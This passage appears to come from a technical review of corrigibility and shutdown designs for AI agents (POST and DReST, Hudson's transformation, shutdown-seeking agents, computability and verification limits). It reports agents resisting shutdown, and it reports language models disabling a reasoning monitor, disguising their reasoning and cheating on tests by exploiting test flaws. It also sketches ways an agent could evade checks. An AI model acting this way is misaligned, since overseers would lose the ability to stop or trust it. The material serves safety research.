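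A further problem resembles the 2015 agent's button-pressing arm. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent can earn $3 or nothing at a later step, and people are likely to shut it down before that step if the toss goes well. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that resists shutdown only after a good result. More of the long trajectories would then include the $3, which raises their average payoff from $2.50 to about $3.33 and leaves the short ones at $2. The agent builds the robot if it is cheap enough. Thornley expects this to be rare, because the agent must commit before the toss and will not pay for resistance once it knows the result.

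Hudson objects that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. After the command, long trajectories may have a probability of one in a million, but an agent following Neutrality+ still counts their value in full. The agent might therefore keep working on a long-term project when it should be preparing to stop.

A neutral agent won't give up anything to avoid shutdown, but it also won't give up anything to make shutdown possible, so it has no reason to repair a broken off switch. Thornley aims only for an agent that people can shut down, not for everything on the 2015 list.

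### Training agents to be neutral

Developers can train for POST with a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent goes through the same environment many times. Each time, its reward is its score divided by the best possible score for the trajectory length it chose, multiplied by a factor that shrinks if it has chosen that length before. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then score as high as possible for that length.

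*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) found that simple gridworld agents can learn to be both neutral and useful. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) then tried the method on neural networks. The agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown, which made the episode longer. Neutrality was how evenly they chose between the two episode lengths, from 0 (always the same one) to 1 (an even split). Usefulness was the share of the available coins they collected for the length they chose.

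After 100 million steps, agents trained with ordinary rewards scored 0 for neutrality on new grids, while DReST agents scored 0.75 with one learning algorithm (PPO) and 0.77 with another (A2C). The DReST agents also scored higher for usefulness, with 0.74 under both algorithms against 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. The researchers suspect that random choices kept the DReST agents from fitting too closely to the training grids. But the usefulness measure doesn't penalise an agent for choosing a short run with fewer coins to collect, which a user might well mind.

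The researchers later found that the order of the options had partly caused their first results on language models, so they reran those experiments. The October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers four open models, each trained on choices between shutdown times and between better and worse work. On new tasks of the same kind, the DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning. They still chose the better work at least about 99 per cent of the time.

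The harder test was whether the models would accept lower scores at either shutdown time to influence when shutdown happened, which they had not practised. In one example, a model has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, scoring 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, scoring 9. It can write a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would not write it. The table shows how often the models made this kind of trade, including in a second test where it raised the expected score by no more than 0.6.

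| Model | Main test, ordinary fine-tuning | Main test, DReST | Small-gain test, ordinary fine-tuning | Small-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

Added randomness alone does not explain the effect. Random answers would push the rates towards 50 per cent, but two of the models fell below that on the small-gain test. The DReST models also still influenced shutdown at least 94 per cent of the time when doing so improved their scores and had no downside.

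But the models still paid in at least about two thirds of cases on the main test. Thornley's argument assumes that an agent satisfies POST, along with several other conditions that competent agents are supposed to meet without special training. These models either learned POST incompletely or don't meet the other conditions. They were also answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, so the test doesn't show what they would do if someone tried to stop them during a task.

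### Refusing only in a forecast

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns almost any goal into one that accepts updates, including shutdown. It has three steps:

1. Give the agent the option of refusing any update at no cost, so that it has no reason to pay for other ways of preventing one.
2. For each action, forecast the long-run value by the original goal if the agent took that action and refused updates.
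3. Reward the agent with that forecast as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses updates, and add a small bonus δ if it chooses to accept them. Set its discount factor to zero, so that it cares only about this immediate reward.

In symbols, where a₀ means taking action a and refusing updates, the new reward is

R(s, a) = Q(s, a₀) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and Q(s, a₀) if it refuses.

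Suppose a robot can walk straight to its target, which has a value of 40, or first press a button that blocks shutdown signals, which has a value of 38. If it doesn't press the button, there is a 50 per cent chance that it receives a shutdown signal on the way, and if it obeys the signal, it gets nothing. Let δ be 1.

| Choice | Original goal | Original goal, with refusal impossible | Transformed goal |
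|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight, refuse shutdown | 40 | – | 40 |
| Walk straight, accept shutdown | 20 | 20 | **41** |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 38 | – | 38 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 38 | 38 | 39 |

With its original goal, the robot walks straight and ignores the shutdown signal. If the designers make refusal impossible, it presses the button. With the transformed goal, it walks straight and obeys the signal. It also has no reason to provoke a shutdown, because it gets the bonus for being willing to shut down, whether or not a signal comes.

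The agent maximizes its immediate reward, but it still takes the long run into account in its task because that reward is a forecast of long-run value. It gives up Thornley's Patience premise, since it won't sacrifice any reward now for more later. It also gives up Backward Induction, because it ranks its actions by what would happen if it refused updates rather than by what it expects to happen.

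Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until the first update request, the agent does as well as one with the original goal. This holds if the original goal attaches no value to itself and the world responds to the agent's actions in the same way whichever goal the agent has. No other corrigible goal does better by the original standard when updates don't count. The agent also has no reason to tamper with its reward, because the reward arrives before its action takes effect.

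In a gridworld test, agents that crossed a certain tile received a shutdown signal 90 per cent of the time. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of runs in one version of the grid and 92 per cent in another, about as often as the signal came. Agents with ordinary rewards, or with an extra reward for shutting down, accepted it in less than 10 per cent of runs. In the second version, agents that couldn't refuse shutdown avoided it by pressing the blocking button in 80 per cent of runs.

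Another experiment gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt stated that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When it also included the transformed version of their goal, this fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The transformed goal made the models easier to stop, but they still cheated about 92 per cent of the time.

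These models had only read a description of the transformed goal, so the result shows that they could follow the description but not whether training would instil the goal. Hudson expects training to work more robustly but hasn't tested it on language models.

The transformation doesn't protect the update channel from an agent that gains by damaging it. If the robot could also pick up something worth 3 next to the button, pressing the button first would be worth 42, while walking straight would be worth 41. Holtman's agent disabled its button for a similar reason. Hudson notes that there is a problem even when the agent would lose nothing by blocking updates, because it is then indifferent to doing so, and advises designers to make sure that the agent always loses something by interfering.

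Like an indifferent agent, an agent that uses this forecast doesn't prepare for an update it knows is coming. It also has to refuse some updates during training to learn what refusing leads to. Designers must therefore build in a working ability to refuse and rely on the agent not to use it. If training fails, that ability makes resistance easier.

### Making shutdown the goal

Shutdown-seeking designs accept the First Theorem's conclusion and make the agent prefer shutdown. This violates the third item on the 2015 list but removes the agent's motive to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed an agent that does useful work in order to be switched off.

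*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes two ways to get work out of an agent whose main goal is to be shut down. Designers can give the agent a second goal to pursue if it fails to shut itself down, or they can promise to switch it off once it has done a reasonable job. They also make shutdown hard for the agent to achieve on its own, so an agent of the expected ability does best by working. An agent far more capable than expected gets past the barriers and switches itself off, which is much better than using the same abilities to take control.

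The idea is most useful as a safeguard against misjudging how capable an agent is, and much less useful for running an everyday assistant. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the reward-maximising agent that seeks death when its rewards are negative as fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts itself down instead of working.

Designers therefore have to make shutdown hard enough to reach that the agent does useful work, but not so hard that it may provoke people into switching it off. If the warehouse robot expects a 90 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off as promised after a month of sorting boxes, but a 99 per cent chance that they will do so today if it starts knocking over shelves, it will knock over the shelves. A more capable agent could make a more serious threat.

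*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* acknowledges that the agent must not shut itself down by blowing up the world. It also warns that the agent might first create other powerful AI systems to make sure it stays off. Those systems would have the goal of keeping this agent off, but nothing would give them the goal of shutting themselves down.

Training could also produce the wrong goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that learns to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. It might then stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps, although its designers wanted it to shut down.

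### How the costs compare

| Design | Usefulness | Planning ahead | What designers must get right | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked utilities | Must ask before each action | The proof for many rounds needs γ below 1/9 | Learned measures of deference, switch access, truth and side effects | Inherit the scores, if creating an agent always copies them |
| POST | Takes risks that make early shutdown likely | Full | What counts as a shutdown signal, and a cost for resisting | No guarantee |
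| Corrigibility transformation | No loss before the first update request | Through a forecast | Official update channels, and a forecast of what refusing would lead to | Corrigible only if designers can list the actions that create other kinds of agent |
| Shutdown-seeking | Works only while shutdown is out of reach | Full | How hard shutdown is, and which routes to it are harmless | May create agents to keep it switched off |

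POST requires the least knowledge of the button. During training, developers need only record when each run ended, not define manipulation or predict what the agent would have done. Thornley argues that a simple condition like this may also be easier to instil than a complicated one, although *Towards Shutdownable Agents* leaves that comparison to future work. The drawback is that POST requires nothing else of the agent, such as honesty or care for the switch.

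None of the designs fully solves the problem of successors. Hudson extends the transformation to penalise any action that creates an agent without the same property, with a penalty larger than anything the agent could gain. The proof assumes a known list of such actions, and Hudson suggests starting the list with training neural networks on goals that aren't corrigible. An agent could get round that list, for example by hiring another company's AI.

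If an agent with POST copies itself, the copies are neutral too, and making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a new training process. In a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of the researchers conceded that POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent won't build a non-neutral agent, but said a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was building, so people would probably notice.

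Designers could combine some of these methods, such as POST and a weak dislike of tampering. The dislike isn't enough on its own, but it gives the agent a reason not to resist. Neutrality needs such a reason, so POST could make even a weak dislike effective.

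## What must be computable for these guarantees to hold?

Several of these designs assume that the agent can compute a number, such as Hudson's forecast of long-run value or Holtman's difference between the values of two goals. A number is computable if some program can find it to any desired accuracy in finite time. An agent may be unable to compute its reward from what it observes, or it may receive its reward but be unable to compute how much future reward to expect. Even if the agent can compute both, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it is corrigible.

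### Rewards an agent can read and rewards it must infer

AIXI doesn't have to compute its present reward, because each percept includes the reward as a number. Q-learning is also given its reward. AIXI still has to predict later rewards, and according to *From AGI to ASI*, its hypotheses cover every computable reward function but no others.

An agent can instead score its own history. Wyeth and Hutter require this score to be continuous, meaning that a long enough stretch of history determines it to any desired accuracy. Otherwise there may be no best policy, even if the score is easy to compute. In their example, an agent that doesn't discount gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes a certain action. Waiting one more step before acting always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

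This affects how designers can write a safety goal. Suppose they give a score of 1 to every history in which the agent never disables its off switch, and 0 to all others. After a million safe steps, the final score could still be 0 or 1. They could make the score continuous by deducting points for each step the switch is disabled and discounting later deductions. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, all steps after the first 50 would account for only about 0.5 per cent of the possible penalty, so the agent would give very little weight to tampering in the distant future.

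Other goals depend on facts that the agent can't observe. Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert robot sees only whether visitors look old enough to drink, and appearances are right two thirds of the time. If its reward depends on who would have a wristband after an identity check, it has to infer each visitor's age from its model. It gains a point for serving an adult and loses one for serving a minor, so it expects 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point for serving someone who looks old enough. If only 40 per cent of such visitors were really adults, the true expected reward would be −0.2, but the robot would go on serving them. Scoring only the visitors whom a human has checked keeps this guess out of the reward.

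Of Nayebi's five scores, deference depends only on the agent's own action. Switch access and caution depend on its beliefs, while truthfulness and usefulness depend on the actual state of the world, which may be hidden. An agent that reports that a corridor is empty can't compute its truthfulness score if somebody might be standing around the corner. It can still be sure of earning the score by reporting only what its observations establish, or by staying silent.

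Hibbard defines the agent's goal by human values, which the agent computes by simulating people inside its learned world-model and having them rate each outcome. The models are programs that always finish, so the agent can compute the ratings in principle. But the ratings come from simulated people, so they could be wrong if the model is wrong.

| Construction | What it depends on | Can the agent observe it? |
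|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Safe Sarsa and the Lattimore–Hutter agent | The reward signal and the executed action | Yes |
| POST training | The score and length of each run | Developers record both |
| Compensatory rewards | The button signal, and the agent's expected value under each goal | Only the signal |
| Ranked utilities | The agent's action and beliefs, the truth of its messages and its usefulness | Only its action and beliefs |
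| Goal-uncertain agents | The human's utility | No, they infer it from behaviour |
| The algorithm for shutdown instructability | The human's true utility function | No |

### How close a computer can get to AIXI

AIXI chooses actions by their expected total future reward. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can make AIXI's choices. If one could, there would also be a computable environment that runs this program, gives no reward while the agent does what the program predicts, and gives the maximum reward forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own course of action, so while it matches the program's predictions, the value it expects falls towards zero. But its prior gives this environment some positive weight w, and no observation ever counts against the environment. If the maximum value is 1, deviating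 must therefore be worth at least w. AIXI would eventually have to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program predicts its choices.

Limit computability is a weaker standard. A quantity is limit computable if some program can be stopped at any time to give a provisional answer, and these answers converge on the right one as the program runs longer. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that the answers need not get closer at every step. In general, nobody can tell when the program has run long enough. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should meet at least this standard, because otherwise it can't guide practical research.

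AIXI in its original form fails even this test, for two reasons:

- **Ties between actions.** Two values that agree to a million digits might differ at the next one, so no finite calculation can confirm that they are equal. Leike and Hutter's remedy is to accept any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best.
- **Futures that end.** The older formula for AIXI's value counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action pays 1 and then the environment ends, while another pays a millionth and is followed by zero reward forever. The older formula favours the millionth. The remedy is to count every reward the agent receives.

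The second problem also affects shutdown. If an agent used the older formula and treated shutdown as the end of its percepts, it would assign no value to anything it achieved before shutting down. It would therefore turn down any reward, however large, if accepting it made shutdown certain.

With both remedies and no negative rewards, AIXI becomes limit computable, even if the margin shrinks towards zero over time. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), presents another limit-computable agent that is also weakly asymptotically optimal, the standard on which weak safe interruptibility is based. Showing that overrides don't impair this agent's learning would require a further proof, like the one Orseau and Armstrong gave for their universal agent.

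AIXI's main difficulty is learning about every computable environment, not planning. If the agent already knows its environment, and that environment is computable and never ends, an ordinary program can find a nearly optimal action. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 1 per cent of the maximum value, the program needs to look only 51 steps ahead. This is still far from practical, because with two actions and two possible percepts at each step, there are about 5 × 10³⁰ sequences to consider.

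Cutting the calculation short works because discounting makes distant rewards negligible. But *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) considers a different class of goals, which favour finding out a hidden fact over merely waiting. Even with only two computable worlds, no single program can compute how well every computable policy does by such a goal. The proof uses policies that simulate another program for a limited time at each step, so the agent always acts promptly, but the policy's value depends on whether the other program ever stops.

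### Why compensation needs more than an off-policy update

Q-learning can ignore an override without access to any true values. Each update needs only one reward and a few estimates from its own table, and later experience can correct those estimates if they are wrong.

A compensatory reward, C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h), must be correct when the agent receives it. The first term is the value the agent would have obtained if nobody had changed its goal. Because the goal was changed, the agent can never check its estimate of that value.

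Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that indifference methods must use the agent's own model, even where it is wrong, so the designers can't calculate the compensatory reward from a more accurate model. Suppose the warehouse robot expects 10 from its old goal and 4 from its new one, while the designers know that the old goal would really have brought 8. If they give the robot 4 in compensation, it will expect to lose 2 by being corrected, and will give up almost that much to avoid correction. Only compensation of 6 makes it indifferent. The designers therefore need access to the agent's own estimates, but some agents, such as evolution strategies, never estimate the value of a situation.

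If the agent can only approximate its values, the compensation is even harder to calculate. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for suitable non-negative utility functions, a program can approximate the value of a policy from below. A partial calculation therefore gives a lower bound on each value, but not on the difference between two values. If the true values are 10 and 4, the right compensation is 6, but a partial calculation might have reached 9 and 2, which gives 7, or 7 and 3, which gives 4. An agent that could foresee the direction of the error would have a reason to hasten or delay its own correction. Armstrong's double indifference is meant to remove a similar incentive, which arises when an agent can choose the estimator that sets its compensation.

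Compensation can also be negative, but Leike and Hutter's result for AIXI assumes nonnegative rewards. Adding a constant to every reward would remove the negative values, but it would also increase the agent's incentive to stay on. Their result therefore doesn't automatically extend to an AIXI with compensatory rewards.

The second term of C requires the agent to predict how well it will pursue its new goal. AIXI can't represent itself among its hypotheses, but reflective AIXI can. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI's oracle is limit computable, so a program with access to random numbers can approximate the whole agent. Reflective AIXI is therefore a better candidate for making this prediction, although its estimates would still be provisional when it is corrected.

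### No program can check every agent

Nayebi asks whether an outsider could check an arbitrary agent, such as one whose values a hacker has overwritten. No method can do this for every agent. This follows from the halting problem, since no program can decide for all programs whether they will eventually stop or run forever.

For any program P, we can build an agent that does nothing except run P one step at a time, and that disables its off switch if P ever stops. This agent violates corrigibility if and only if P stops, so a checker that could correctly decide whether any given agent is corrigible would solve the halting problem. No such checker can exist. If P searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers, proving that the agent is corrigible would amount to proving the conjecture.

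Unsafe agents are easier to identify than safe ones. A checker that simulates every possible course of events will eventually come across a violation if one is possible, but if the agent is safe, the search may never end. (Nayebi's formal statement gives the unsafe agents a level of difficulty that the proof establishes for the safe ones. This doesn't affect the main result.)

Nayebi shows that adding human or AI oversight to the checker doesn't solve the problem. One form of oversight is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against an answer in front of a judge. Even if the checker could consult a perfect record of which debates are valid, someone could build the same kind of agent around a program that also consults that record.

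The result also applies to the 2015 requirement that successors obey shutdown commands. If an agent can write any program as its successor, no general test can determine which successors are corrigible. Nayebi's design avoids this problem by assuming that every new agent inherits the original's values.

### Checking a limited number of steps

The problem becomes decidable if the checker only has to find out whether the agent could violate corrigibility within a fixed number of steps, H. Each simulated run then ends, so the checker could in principle try every possible outcome of every random event.

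Nayebi proposes a faster method that runs the agent many times in a simulator and estimates how often it misbehaves. The running time grows only polynomially with the length of the program that describes the agent and its environment, as long as H does too. The method also adds random noise to the results to protect private data. Nayebi considers it practical for runs as long as those in current safety tests.

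But this test establishes less than Nayebi's proposition claims. The proposition defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation within H steps, yet the test passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below 1/4. An agent that disabled its switch in one run out of 100 would almost certainly pass.

A stricter checker, without the added noise, could reject any agent that misbehaved even once. About 3,000 clean runs would then rule out a violation rate above one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, and about 3 million would rule out a rate above one in a million. No practical number of runs would expose an agent that draws 100 random bits and misbehaves only if they are all zero. The test would also miss an agent that waits until step H + 1 to misbehave, or one that misbehaves only in situations the simulator leaves out.

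### Proving that one agent is corrigible

Undecidability rules out a single method that can check every program, but a particular program can still be easy to check. For example, a loop that counts to ten always stops. Hibbard's world-models contain only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed in advance, so the models always stop and nobody has to test them. Designers can restrict an agent's form in a similar way.

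A warehouse robot with 1,000 possible positions and a remote control that either works or doesn't has 2,000 possible states. If the robot's policy is fixed, a checker can list every state it could reach from its starting point and see whether it disables the remote in any of them. The list has at most 2,000 entries, and the result holds for all future time. In theory, the same method would work for any agent, because every real computer has finite memory. But 1,000 bits of memory allow about 10³⁰¹ states, far too many to list.

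For a larger agent, designers can limit the proof to a small component. Suppose every command to the robot's motors passes through a module that replaces it with "stand still" whenever the stop signal is on. A proof about this module holds for any planner that can't alter it, even one that nobody can predict. The proof establishes obedience but not the rest of corrigibility, since the planner could still talk people out of pressing the stop button.

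Orseau and Armstrong proved that their universal agent is weakly safely interruptible, even though it is uncomputable. By contrast, the agent that runs P is simple to build but may be impossible to certify.

Nayebi lists three ways to deal with undecidability: restricting agents to a checkable class, accepting statistical guarantees, and relying on layers of incentives, detection and response. In the full version of the paper, Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept restricted agents. The workshop version adds that the five scores already effectively restrict the agent.

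A proof about the original program doesn't cover a hacked replacement. Operators can detect a replacement without analysing it by comparing the running code with the code in the proof, and they can stop the agent if the two differ. This works only for parts of the agent that are supposed to stay the same. If the agent keeps learning, its values or network weights will change, so the proof has to cover the learning rule, as the theorem for Q-learning does.
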